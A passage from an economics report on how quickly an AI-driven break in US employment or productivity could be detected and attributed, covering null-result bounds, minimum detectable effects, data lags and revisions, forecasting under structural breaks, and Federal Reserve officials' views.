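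The rise in unemployment also accounts for less than half of the missing jobs. These jobs equal about 0.9 percent of the labor force, but the unemployment rate is only about 0.4 points higher than in late 2022. Most of the people who might have held them must be working elsewhere, not looking for work, or not in the country. Estimates based on unemployment would miss a graduate who works in a shop instead of an office, so they may understate the structural change in white-collar work.

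### What the recovery suggests

Ahn and Carollo report that job finding among workers with high AI exposure and high AI adoption began to recover in the first half of 2026. Irwin reports that finance and insurance added 162,000 openings in October, and professional and business services added 108,000. If AI were steadily replacing these workers, better models and wider use should have worsened their prospects. But one month of data is weak evidence, and the hiring rate did not rise with openings. The employment gap among young workers was also still widening in June.

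Ahn and Carollo suggest that firms held back on hiring because they were unsure about the economy and what AI could do. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) describes an IT services firm, from the Federal Reserve's survey of business contacts, that had paused hiring while it considered using AI instead. If the firm later finds it still needs the people, AI will have caused a temporary shock.

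Long job searches could still turn a temporary shock into lasting damage. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) finds that long-term unemployment (six months or more) has been stable since August 2025 but makes up a larger share of unemployment in most age and education groups than before the pandemic.

### Interest rates and retraining

Lower interest rates help only with the cyclical part of the hiring shortfall. If the central bank keeps rates low to bring back jobs that firms no longer need, the main effect is higher inflation.

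Retraining can help a bookkeeper replaced by software move into work that employers want done, but when jobs are scarce everywhere, a retrained applicant may only take a job that would have gone to someone else. Borovičková and Macaluso point out that programs for highly exposed occupations would miss the larger part of the decline in job finding. The 0.17-percentage-point rise in the natural rate of unemployment corresponds to roughly 290,000 of the 6.9 million people unemployed.

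Even if the weakness in hiring is cyclical, it doesn't necessarily justify lower interest rates now. With inflation at 3.7 percent, economists still expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates after the weak November jobs report, according to Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026). A higher natural rate of unemployment would strengthen the case for an increase, because 4.0 percent unemployment would then mean a tighter job market than it did in 2022. If payroll growth is slow mainly because the labor force is shrinking, neither lower rates nor retraining will speed it up much.

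## How quickly could an AI-driven break be identified with confidence?

A sudden wave of layoffs in AI-exposed jobs would show up in US unemployment data within about three months. A slowly growing gap between exposed jobs and others would take roughly four to five years to detect, and a gradual rise in productivity growth probably a decade or more. Showing that the change is lasting and that AI caused it would usually take longer. Many studies have so far found no effect of AI on employment, but they are too imprecise to rule out a substantial one.

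### What the null results exclude

A null result, meaning a finding of no statistically significant effect, is informative only if its confidence interval excludes effects large enough to matter. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) apply this test using an extreme case in which all the time that workers save with AI turns into lost employment.

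Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed US adults aged 18 to 64 told surveys that they used generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 percent of the time they worked. They reported saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours by doing so, or about 0.36 hours for each hour of AI use. Write $h_o$ for the share of work time in occupation $o$ that people do with AI. The assumed effect on employment $L_o$ is

$$\Delta \ln L_o = -q\,h_o$$

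where $q$ measures how strongly employment responds. In the extreme case $q$ is 0.36, so an occupation loses about 0.36 percent of its jobs for each percentage point of work time done with AI. Meng and Chen then find the largest $q$ that the employment data allow:

1. Compare employment in more and less exposed occupations, following a design by the Yale Budget Lab. Between early 2022 and early 2026, employment in the exposed group rose 1.3 percent relative to the other group, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −5.0 to +7.6 percent.
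2. Estimate how much more the exposed group uses AI. If AI hours are proportional to exposure, the difference is about 13 percent of work time.
3. Divide the worst case in the interval by this difference. The result is 5.0 / 12.8, or about 0.39.

The data are therefore consistent with any $q$ up to 0.39. That includes the extreme case of 0.36, in which all the saved time turns into job losses and relative employment falls by about 4.6 percent, just inside the interval. (The 12.8 and 4.6 are approximations from Meng and Chen's results, since they do the calculation occupation by occupation.) A second comparison, based on work by Bharat Chandar, gives an upper bound of 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35.

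In the extreme case, the whole country would have up to 2.2 percent fewer jobs, or about 3.6 million. The unemployment rate has risen by only about 0.4 percentage points since late 2022, so most of the people affected would need to have found other work or left the labor force. The null results do not rule that out.

The gap between 0.39 and 0.36 is small. One variant of the calculation stopped excluding the extreme case when Meng and Chen increased the number of random resamples of the data from 499 to almost two million. If AI hours grew by another 10% and the employment interval stayed the same, the upper bound would fall to just under 0.36.

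The assumptions matter more than this margin:

- Employment responds equally strongly to an hour of AI use in every occupation.
- AI hours are proportional to an occupation's exposure score.
- The people in the survey of AI use are comparable to those in the employment data.
- Without AI, employment in both groups would have grown at the same rate.
- People who lose exposed jobs do not move into the comparison group, which would make the measured gap larger than the loss of jobs.

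The second assumption looks doubtful. Across 22 broad occupation groups, AI hours rise with exposure at only about 0.23 times the rate that proportionality implies (interval −0.09 to 0.56). If the same were true of detailed occupations, the exposed group would use AI for only about 3 percent more of its work time than the other group. The extreme case would then lower the exposed group's relative employment by about 1 percent. This comparison could not detect an effect that small, because its interval is more than 12 points wide. Meng and Chen caution that broad groups may not reveal the pattern among detailed occupations, and they acknowledge making several methodological choices after seeing the results.

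### The smallest effect a study could find

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic looked at unemployment instead of employment. Their exposure score counts only tasks that people use Claude for at work, and gives half weight to those where people work alongside it. They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30 percent whose jobs had no measured exposure, and found no significant change in the unemployment gap between the two groups since ChatGPT's release.

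They also estimate that they could have detected a change of about 1 percentage point. That would mean roughly 430,000 more unemployed people in the exposed quarter of workers, enough to raise the national rate by a quarter of a point. Their method should easily detect their example of a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which the exposed group's unemployment rate doubles from 3 to 6 percent.

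Meng and Chen repeated this comparison with data through January 2026. The unemployment gap had widened by 0.21 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −0.15 to 0.58. The width of the interval gives the standard error:

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{0.58 + 0.15}{2 \times 1.96} \approx 0.19$$

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study would find with 80 percent probability. For four out of five estimates to pass the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

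$$\text{minimum detectable effect} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.19 \approx 0.5 \text{ points}$$

If the true change were 0.21 points, as estimated, a study of this precision would find it only about one time in five.

The 0.5 points are an average over the 38 months with data, so a gap that grew steadily from zero would have to reach about 1 point by the end.

Errors average out less over a shorter period, so an effect must be larger for a study to detect it. How much larger depends on where the errors come from. Survey error in a single month's gap is about a third of a point, judging by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' published thresholds. Over 38 months, survey error would account for less than a tenth of the variance in Meng and Chen's estimate. Most of the rest probably arises because individual occupations did well or badly for reasons specific to them, such as a slump in advertising, and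 these differences can last for years. The table gives the minimum detectable effect in points under two assumptions, of which the second is probably closer to the truth.

| Months of data after the change | All errors average out over time | Only survey error averages out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.86 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 1.31 | 0.63 |
| 12 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| 24 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 38 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 60 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
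| 120 | 0.29 | 0.51 |

In the last column, waiting more than two years hardly helps, because an effect smaller than half a point cannot be detected no matter how long the data series is.

Even a significant change may not come from AI. Meng and Chen also ran the comparison for November 2015 to January 2019, before generative AI could have had any effect, and the gap widened by 0.31 points (−0.03 to 0.68), more than the 0.21 points after ChatGPT's release. One earlier period is not enough to measure such drift well, but if drift of about 0.25 points is typical, a change would have to be about 0.9 points or more to stand out clearly. That threshold is close to Massenkoff and McCrory's estimate of 1 point.

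### How long three kinds of break would take to identify

Detecting a change, judging that it will last and attributing it to AI are separate steps, and the first can come long before the other two. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first documented the gap in young workers' employment in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, using payroll records large enough to make sampling error small. More than a year later, economists still disagree about the cause, and nobody can yet know whether the gap will last.

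The times below are rough calculations made for this report. Each is the time from the start of the break until a test has an 80 percent chance of success. Because economists would check the data repeatedly, detection requires a $t$ of 3, close to the threshold for a break at an unknown date, instead of 1.96. The true effect must then be 3.84 standard errors to have an 80 percent chance of detection.

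| Scenario | Detect a change | Judge it lasting | Attribute it to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment in the most exposed quarter of workers jumps from 3 to 6 percent | 1–3 months | 2–3 years | 2–3 years |
| The unemployment gap grows by 0.25 points a year | 3.5–5 years | 5–9 years | 5.5–7 years at the earliest |
| Productivity growth rises from 1.5 to 3.0 percent over five years | 9–19 years | 9–19 years | 9–19 years at the earliest |

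**Sudden displacement.** One to three months of data are enough to detect a jump of 3 points. To judge whether it will last, economists have to wait until a temporary gap would have narrowed noticeably. If a temporary gap shrank by 2 percent each month, it would average about 2.1 points in its second year, 0.9 points less than a lasting gap. That is about the smallest difference that 12 months of data can detect in the first column of the table above, so the wait would be about two years. If the gap shrank as slowly as US unemployment fell after its peak in October 2009, the wait would be about three years.

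A 3-point jump would be far too large to be ordinary drift, but a slump in finance or software could cause one without AI. To attribute the jump to AI, researchers would need to show that firms using more AI cut more jobs than similar firms using less. That would take perhaps a year of records after the jump, and those records are published with a lag of nine months to two years.

A gap that grows by a quarter of a point a year becomes detectable after about 43 months if only survey error averages out. The best approach in that case is to look at the latest 12 months, when the gap is largest. If all errors average out, it is better to use the whole period, and detection takes about 56 months.

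Such a gap may already exist. If it started with ChatGPT's release, it would have averaged about 0.4 points through January 2026, well inside Meng and Chen's interval, and researchers could expect to detect it between mid-2026 and mid-2027. If it started in early 2024, which fits the timing of the decline within firms in the payroll data, they could expect to detect it between August 2027 and September 2028.

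Judging whether a gap will last takes longer when it grows slowly than when it appears suddenly, because the slow one is only about 1 point wide when economists detect it. If it keeps growing, another two years or so would distinguish it from a temporary gap that has started to fade. If it stops growing, that would take four years or more. The time for attribution is how long the gap would need to exceed ordinary drift of 0.25 points. Exceeding that drift rules out only drift as the cause, so researchers would still need evidence that the gap is larger where people use AI more.

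**A slow rise in productivity growth.** With quarterly noise of 3 percentage points, detecting a rise in productivity growth from 1.5 to 3.0 percent would take about 19 years using productivity data alone. Adding hourly pay and consumption, as Kahn and Rich do, could cut this to about 14 years if the noise in the three series has a correlation of 0.5, and to 9 years if it is uncorrelated.

Forecasters recognized earlier shifts of about this size in four to six years, but they accepted less certainty. The calculation gives five years if it uses the three series, assumes their noise is unrelated, and requires only an even chance of reaching a $t$ of 1.96. A stricter standard may also be too slow to be useful. By the Cleveland Fed's dates, the fast growth that began in 1997 lasted eight years, so it would have ended before anyone detected it by the table's standard.

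By the time economists detected such a rise, it would have lasted longer than most cyclical booms, so the second step would add little time. Attributing the rise to AI would require comparing industries. If the whole rise came from industries with half of all hours worked, their productivity growth would rise by 3 percentage points and growth elsewhere would not change. Detecting that difference would take about 19 years if the noise in the two halves is uncorrelated, but about 9 years if the correlation is 0.5, because the comparison removes noise that both halves share. Even then, the pre-trend in AI-exposed industries would leave the cause in doubt.

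### Late and revised data

The calculations assume that data arrive immediately and are never revised. In practice, the fastest sources contain little information about AI, and the most detailed ones take longer to be published. The table draws on Goldschlag (2026), in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, and on Berger's release dates for the full count of jobs.

| Source | What it measures | Publication lag |
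|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey | Unemployment, including by last occupation | Less than a month |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Share of firms using AI | Less than a month |
| Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages | Nearly all jobs, by industry | About five months |
| Quarterly Workforce Indicators | Hires and separations by industry and age | About three quarters |
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics | Jobs and pay by occupation | Until the following spring |
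| Annual Business Survey | Detailed use of AI by firms | About two years |

Payroll figures come out quickly but change later. Each month, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) surveys almost 120,000 businesses and government bodies (Baker 2026, *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers*). Once a year, it adjusts the results to unemployment insurance records, which cover almost everyone. BLS lowered the job count for March 2025 by 862,000, or 0.5 percent (BLS, *CES Benchmark Announcement*). The preliminary revision for March 2026 is a much smaller cut of 79,000 (BLS 2026, *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)*).

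Over the last ten years, the average revision has been 0.2 percent, up or down. At today's level of employment, that is about 27,000 jobs a month when spread over a year, more than half of the recent average monthly gain of 47,000. On the usual schedule, the final revision covering November 2026 will not come until February 2028.

These revisions are also hard to predict. In *The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate*, Berger (2026) had three-quarters of the underlying data and thought a small upward revision was most likely. The next day, the Bureau announced a small downward one. He adds that the previous year's revision arose mainly because firms had reported different job counts to the two sources, so even the fuller count may be wrong.

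Comparing AI-exposed jobs with other jobs is safer than using national totals, because an error that affects both groups equally cancels out. But the 2025 revision included reconstructed data for commercial banks, which belong to one of the most AI-exposed sectors. A change like that can create an apparent break in exposed industries even when nothing has happened to their workers.

### The missing survey of October 2025

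During the federal government shutdown from October 1 to November 12, 2025, the Census Bureau stopped all work on the household survey behind the unemployment rate, and it never collected the October data. When interviews resumed, the response rate fell to a record low of 64.0 percent, from an average of 68.4 percent over the previous 12 months.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* reports that the change in the unemployment rate needed for statistical significance rose from 0.21 percentage points in September to 0.26 in November, partly because the November comparison covered two months instead of one. Unemployment also reached its recent peak of 4.5 percent in November 2025, so the data are least precise around the turning point.

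One missing month hardly matters for studies that average over several years, since it raises the standard error of a 39-month average by little more than 1 percent. The loss is greater for research on job finding, which follows the same people from one month to the next. Without October, researchers can't observe who found work between September and October or between October and November.

### Unreliable measures of AI use

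Researchers also lack a stable measure of which jobs AI affects. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* points out that measures of exposure and actual use rank many occupations differently. Several clerical occupations, for example, have high potential exposure but low current use. In computer and mathematical jobs, AI could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, but only 33 percent count toward Massenkoff and McCrory's score. Misclassifying jobs usually makes an effect look smaller, which delays detection.

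Surveys of firms are also hard to compare over time and with each other. In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI to produce goods and services and began asking whether they used it in any business function. The reported share jumped from 10 to 17 percent. A researcher who overlooked the new wording would mistake the jump for a sharp break in AI adoption. Estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2025 ranged from 9 to 78 percent, depending on the source and the definition.

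Firms' explanations for layoffs cannot replace such data. Brookings notes that a chief executive can more proudly blame AI for job cuts than admit to overhiring after the pandemic. An analyst who counts layoff announcements that mention AI would therefore probably detect a break too early and attribute too much of it to AI. In the Census Bureau's survey, more than 95 percent of firms said AI had not changed their employment, and the rest were about evenly split between those reporting increases and those reporting decreases.

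Goldschlag expects firms' own assessments of how AI has affected their hiring to become less reliable over time, which is a reason to collect them now. A firm that has used AI for years will also have reorganized its work and bought other software, and its managers may no longer know which of these changed its hiring.

### Data that would shorten the wait

Meng and Chen ask for data on AI hours by occupation, which would let researchers group jobs by how much people actually use AI. If this doubled the difference in AI use between the two groups, the gap in the second scenario would widen by half a point a year instead of a quarter point. Detection would then take about 36 months instead of 56 if all errors average out, and about 25 months instead of 43 if only survey error does.

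A larger household survey would help less, because doubling the number of households would reduce survey error but not the differences between occupations that seem to cause most of the uncertainty. A larger survey would be more useful for narrow groups. Goldschlag considers the current one unsuitable for studying, say, programmers aged 22 to 25. Massenkoff and McCrory estimated that the rate at which young workers started jobs exposed to AI had fallen by 14 percent, but even that fall was barely statistically significant in this survey.

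Goldschlag proposes adding occupations to the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which cover millions of workers but record only their industry. The Census Bureau could take occupations from tax returns, or states could collect them from employers, as Washington State already does. Researchers could then use public data to check results from private payroll records, whose sample of employers isn't representative.

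He also wants the Census Bureau to link firms' answers about AI use to records on their workers. The linked data would help most with attribution, because they would show whether firms that use AI hire fewer people than similar firms that don't, and how the firms that use AI were hiring before they adopted it.

Using Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's results from linked Danish data, Meng and Chen calculate that job losses among early-career workers amounted to at most about 35 percent of the time AI saved. Their US comparisons can't exclude 100 percent. The Danish figure assumes, among other things, that AI saves all users the same amount of time, and it measures a different response in a different population. Still, it comes from comparing workplaces that encouraged AI use with those that didn't, which is much closer to measuring AI's effect than comparing occupations by their exposure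 to AI.

Better data can't remove the wait to see whether a change lasts, because that depends on how long temporary shocks take to fade.

### Does faster progress make past delays a poor guide?

AI models are improving much faster than earlier technologies did. Soto and colleagues report that in March 2023, GPT-4 could complete software tasks that take a human expert about 4 minutes, with a 50% success rate. By February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do the same for tasks that take an hour. By November 2026, METR, the independent evaluator that compiles these estimates, put the figure at up to 27 hours for public models, on newer and harder tasks. If employment effects grew at a similar pace, they would soon be too large to miss.

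Use of AI at work has grown much more slowly. If the share of work hours spent using AI rose from about 4 percent in late 2024 to 6 percent by mid-2026, it would take about two and a half years to double at that rate. Soto and colleagues explain that a firm has to connect a model to its own systems before it can replace a whole workflow, which is often expensive. A model that can do a task in a test may therefore not affect employment for years.

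The job market as a whole has not changed unusually fast so far. Brookings reports that the mix of occupations has shifted over the past three years about as quickly as it did after the arrival of commercial computers in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996. This is evidence against a large effect so far, but it is little help in predicting the next few years. Carollo and colleagues think most of the transition is still ahead, and AI is already speeding up research, including research on AI itself.

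Past delays in identifying breaks are a better guide to some steps than to others. Faster AI progress could produce larger effects that are easier to detect. It can't make a business cycle end sooner, so it does little to shorten the wait to see whether a change lasts. It may also make it harder to attribute a change to AI, because exposure scores based on older models become outdated faster.

Even detection might not come much earlier if the effect starts small. Suppose the unemployment gap starts at 0.1 points and doubles every year. By the same standard as before, economists could detect it after about three and a half to four years, hardly sooner than the gap that grows by a quarter of a point a year. By then it would be between 1.1 and 1.8 points, and it would double again over the next year.

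## How should forecasts and decisions be made before the answer is known?

Forecasters should give a probability to each plausible trend and report the full range of outcomes, because a single figure can be an outcome that nobody expects. Decision-makers can act on fairly weak evidence of a break if the action is easy to reverse and waiting would do a lot of harm, but they need much stronger evidence if the action is permanent and better data will arrive soon. Federal Reserve officials disagree about AI's promise, but several said in 2026 that the data do not yet show a lasting rise in productivity growth.

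### Why breaks make forecasts fail

Every forecasting model leaves something out, but that alone rarely makes its forecasts much worse than before. If a model of hiring omits interest rates, its past errors already reflect that, so its future errors will be about as large as its past ones. Michael Clements and David Hendry, who developed this theory in the 1990s, found that the usual cause of sudden forecast failure is a change in the average around which a series moves. For unemployment that is a level shift, and for productivity growth it is a growth shift. Changes in a model's other coefficients can make its errors larger, but the errors still average zero if the averages of the series stay the same.

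Suppose unemployment tends to return to 4 percent, closing a fifth of the remaining gap each quarter, until a structural break permanently raises that level to 5 percent. With unemployment at 5 percent, a model built on the old pattern forecasts 4.4 percent a year ahead. A year later, unemployment is still 5 percent and the model forecasts 4.4 percent again. Even if the model described the economy perfectly before the break, it will keep repeating this error until someone changes the 4 percent.

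### How much old data to use

The obvious response to a break is to discard all the data from before it. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that this is often a mistake. Older data bias the forecast toward the old average, but they also reduce the effect of noise. For a forecast that is simply the average of past growth, the expected squared error is

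$$\left(\text{shift}\times\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}\right)^2 + \frac{\text{noise}^2}{n_1+n_2}$$

where $n_1$ is the number of observations from before the break and $n_2$ the number since. The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. The table applies the formula to productivity growth with 16 quarters since the break and quarterly noise of 3 points. It gives the typical error in estimating the new trend, in percentage points.

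| Data used | No shift | Shift of 0.7 | Shift of 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 16 quarters since the break | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Those and 16 older quarters | 0.53 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Those and 40 older quarters | 0.40 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| Those and 184 older quarters | 0.21 | 0.68 | 1.58 |
| Average of the first three forecasts | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.85 |

Syverson measured a shift of about 0.7 points between the 2010s and the years since mid-2022. Even if that shift is real, a forecaster should still use older data, because four years of noisy figures are a poor guide by themselves. If the shift were 1.7 points, the gap between the two historical regimes, using older data would make the forecast worse.

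Minimizing the formula gives the best share of older data in the sample:

$$\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2} = \frac{\text{noise}^2}{2\,n_2\times\text{shift}^2}$$

This is 57 percent, or about 22 older quarters, for a shift of 0.7 points, and 10 percent, or about two quarters, for a shift of 1.7 points. For any shift below about 0.5 points, the formula gives more than 100 percent, which means using all the available data. Pesaran and Timmermann find the same pattern in more general regressions. Older data help most when the break is small, when it is recent, and when the series has become noisier.

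The formula requires the size and date of the break, which the forecaster doesn't know. Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations show that the results depend heavily on how accurately the forecaster can date the break. *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* shows that if the break changes how long shocks last, rather than the average, the best window also depends on whether shocks now last longer or fade sooner.

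The choice of window matters for forecasts of average growth over five or ten years, such as those used in government budgets, but it matters little for next quarter's figure, where noise of 3 points is much larger than any other effect.

### Averaging forecasts

A forecaster who doesn't know the date or size of the break can average forecasts from several windows. If growth was 1.5 percent before the break and 2.2 percent after it, the first three windows in the table give forecasts of 2.2, 1.85 and 1.7 percent, which average 1.9 percent. Each of the latest 16 quarters then counts about six times as much as each of the oldest 24. The Kalman updating rule also gives recent data more weight, but reduces the weight smoothly with age.

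For a shift of 0.7 points, the average has a smaller typical error than any single window in the table. When the shift is large, the average does worse than the post-break data alone, with an error of 0.85 points against 0.75. Pesaran and Timmermann likewise recommend averaging for small breaks. For a large and well-defined break, they suggest choosing the window that would have forecast best in the recent past. That requires a reasonable number of observations since the break, and there are few for AI.

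### Correcting for recent errors

Another common remedy is intercept correction, which adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. If a model forecast 1.3 percent growth and actual growth was 3.0 percent, the forecaster adds 1.7 percentage points to the next forecast. If the shift is lasting, this removes the bias at once.

Adding the latest error to a forecast also adds that error's noise. Suppose trend growth has risen from 1.3 to 3.0 percent and a model still forecasts 1.3. With noise of 3 points, its typical error for the next quarter is 3.4 points. Adding the latest error raises that to 4.2 points, so the correction makes the forecast worse even though the break is real. Once 16 quarters have passed since the break, adding their average error instead lowers the typical error to 3.1 points, but this is the same as forecasting the average growth since the break.

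Correcting for a temporary shock can make the next forecast much worse. Unemployment jumped by more than 10 points in April 2020, to 14.8 percent. A forecaster who added an error of that size to the next forecast would have predicted about 25 percent for May, but unemployment fell. Data revisions cause a milder version of the same problem. The two published estimates of productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026, 3.6 and 4.9 percent, would give corrections that differ by 1.3 points. Castle and Clements, in *Robust approaches to forecasting*, list both measurement errors and one-off shocks among the problems such methods must handle.

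Intercept correction is more useful when several errors in a row have the same sign. In *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry treat a run of growing errors in one direction as the signal that a trend has changed. They first correct for each error, then replace the corrections with a new trend. This suits a fairly smooth series such as the number of people employed, but such a run would be hard to see in quarterly productivity growth.

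### A forecast that neither regime predicts

If only two trends are plausible, a forecaster can weight them by their probabilities. With a 40 percent chance of 3.0 percent growth and a 60 percent chance of 1.3, the forecast is

$$0.4 \times 3.0 + 0.6 \times 1.3 = 1.98$$

This figure of about 2.0 percent has the smallest expected squared error, but it is not the average growth rate in either regime. If the current regime lasts ten years, output per hour will rise about 34 percent at 3.0 percent growth or about 14 percent at 1.3 percent, while the weighted forecast implies 22 percent. With quarterly noise of 3 points, growth has only about an 11 percent chance of averaging within a quarter point of 2.0 percent over the decade, compared with a 24 percent chance of averaging that close to 1.3 percent and a 16 percent chance for 3.0 percent.

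People who use the forecast therefore need the whole distribution. A budget office that plans for 2.0 percent growth will probably collect either much more revenue than planned or much less, and it may care much more about a shortfall. The single figure also doesn't show whether forecasters are undecided between two very different growth rates or confident of steady 2.0 percent growth.

The probabilities are uncertain too. Musalem (2026), president of the St. Louis Fed, reports in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* that the bank's staff put the probability of a high-growth regime at 25 percent for the first quarter of 2026. The San Francisco Fed's estimate from labor productivity was 57 percent one quarter earlier. The probability-weighted growth forecasts are about 1.7 and 2.3 percent, respectively. Two regimes may also be too few, since AI could raise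 growth beyond anything in the historical data.

### When to act

Let $p$ be the probability of a lasting break. Acting on a break that isn't there has a cost $F$, and waiting when the break is real has a cost $W$. Acting is better on average when $pW$ is larger than $(1-p)F$, so the threshold is

$$p^* = \frac{F}{F+W}$$

If a false alarm and a failure to respond to a real structural break would do equal harm, one should act once the probability of a break reaches 50 percent. Waiting for the 95 percent confidence that researchers often require would make sense only if a false alarm did 19 times as much harm as failing to respond to a real break.

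Reversible actions have a lower $F$. A state can end a retraining course that nobody turns out to need, but a university that closes its accounting department will struggle to reopen it. In the table, the loss from waiting is 2 units for each year that the break goes unaddressed. The loss from a false alarm is 10 units if the action is permanent and 1 unit if it can be undone after a year.

| Action | Time until the answer is clear | $F$ | $W$ | Act if the probability is above |
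|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 1 year | 10 | 2 | 83% |
| Reversible | 1 year | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| Permanent | 9 years | 10 | 18 | 36% |

With a 40 percent chance of a break and an answer due within a year, only the reversible action is worth taking. The last row is closer to the case of productivity, where detecting a break could take nine years or more. The losses from waiting that long for proof are so large that even a permanent step can be justified when a break is less likely than not.

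Waiting can also do permanent damage, either through hysteresis in the job market or through a loss of public trust if a central bank lets inflation persist.

The slow recognition of the 1970s productivity slowdown shows how much harm waiting can do. Musalem notes that ending the inflation of that decade took a severe recession. Interest rates also stayed high long after inflation began to fall, because the Federal Reserve had lost credibility.

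Narayana Kocherlakota made the opposite error in 2010, when he mistook a mostly cyclical rise in unemployment for a lasting mismatch between workers and jobs. If the Federal Reserve had stopped supporting demand because of that diagnosis, the recovery would probably have been even slower.

The Federal Reserve relied less on faster productivity growth in the 1990s than people often remember. As Musalem describes it, officials held off on raising rates but didn't lower them to accommodate the boom. They kept the main rate above 5 percent while underlying inflation fell from around 3 percent toward 2. They cut rates in 1998 because of a financial crisis and began raising them again within a year. If productivity growth had slowed again, officials could have reversed such a policy with fairly little economic harm.

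### Naming indicators in advance

Brault and colleagues list signs that central banks could watch. Long or occupation-specific spells of unemployment would suggest structural change, as would wage and price increases concentrated in industries that benefit from AI. A short rise in unemployment across most occupations, or inflation in most sectors, would suggest a change in demand. They give no thresholds, so two people who disagree could each claim that the same figures support their view.

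A usable plan would name the series, the date, the threshold and the action that follows. For example, an agency might write down now that it will expand retraining if the unemployment gap between the most exposed quarter of workers and unexposed workers has widened by more than 0.9 percentage points by the end of 2028. Smaller changes are hard to tell from ordinary drift. The agency should also write down how likely that result is under each explanation. Suppose it starts with a 25 percent probability that AI is causing lasting displacement, and judges the chance of passing the threshold to be 60 percent if so and 10 percent if not. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of displacement to 67 percent if the gap passes the threshold and lowers it to 13 percent if it doesn't.

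The probabilities in this example are guesses, but writing them down early prevents anyone from picking the most dramatic of 20 indicators afterward. It also forces forecasters to state what evidence would count against their view. A believer in the productivity J-curve, for example, would have to name a date by which the harvest phase should begin. Forecasters also have to specify which data vintage they will use and what they will do if the survey changes, as the Census Bureau's question on AI use did in 2025.

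### What Federal Reserve officials say

Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) describes three scenarios that Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, presented on November 16, 2026. In the first, AI raises growth persistently and the country stays close to full employment. In the second, growth also rises, but displaced workers push unemployment above the level consistent with full employment. In the third, AI disappoints, share prices fall and unemployment rises. The economy eventually recovers, but without the productivity gains. The first two scenarios involve a structural break, while the third is a temporary boom followed by a temporary slump.

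Warsh called these "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts", and said the Federal Reserve's staff had begun using simple models to assess such possibilities. Scenarios like these help officials prepare, but choosing between policies also requires at least rough probabilities. Warsh was cautious about the current data, saying that productivity growth had been reasonably strong but had not yet broken out "definitively and structurally".

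Other officials put the problem in similar terms:

- John Williams, president of the New York Fed, calls it the "recognition problem". Williams (2026), in *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*, argues for robust policies, meaning ones that work acceptably whichever view turns out to be right.
- Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, judges AI by what growth, productivity, inflation and the labor market look like today. Daly (2026), in *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR’s Policy Forum*, sees a technology-driven growth boom, but not yet a productivity gain on the scale of electrification.
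- Philip Jefferson, the vice chair, has warned that AI investment is adding to inflation pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026). He considers the timing and size of the productivity gains uncertain.

The staff's forecasts have also become less certain. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) notes that the minutes of the June meeting cite AI's possible effects as an important reason for elevated uncertainty. Those minutes mention AI more than 20 times, up from one mention a year earlier.

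Musalem is the most explicit about what he would do. He won't base policy on a 25 percent probability, and wants to resist inflation now and lower rates later if the gains arrive. By the threshold formula, 25 percent is too low only if a false alarm does more than a third as much harm as waiting. Musalem thinks a false alarm would do a great deal of harm because, although a rate cut is easy to reverse, lost trust in the inflation target is hard to regain.

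He also doubts that faster productivity growth would call for lower interest rates. A brief gain mostly reduces costs, but a lasting one also raises spending and therefore interest rates. In Williams's simulations, faster productivity growth lowers inflation noticeably only while households and firms are slow to recognize it. If they recognize it immediately, the effect is less than a tenth of a percentage point. So even a policymaker who was sure of a break would not know from that alone whether to raise or lower rates.

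Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan's *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation* (2026) offers some evidence that waiting does little harm. In their model, a central bank that fights inflation harder during a technology boom reduces output and hours worked in the short run but barely slows adoption. They also find that since early 2023, banks' investment credit to industries supplying the AI buildout has grown about 6 percent more than credit to other borrowers, although those industries' loan rates rose 0.4 percentage points more. The credit evidence is only suggestive, because strong demand for loans would raise both lending and rates.

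Brault and colleagues, by contrast, lean toward tolerating somewhat higher inflation for a time. When workers and capital have to move between industries, pay and prices rise in the growing ones but fall slowly in the shrinking ones. Inflation can then rise even when unemployment is high, and fighting it too hard could slow the adjustment.

For now, the committee is closer to Musalem's view. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* that many of Warsh's colleagues signaled support for further rate increases, including in December. Warsh himself has often argued that AI could let the economy grow faster without more inflation, which might allow lower rates.

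### What forecasters expect

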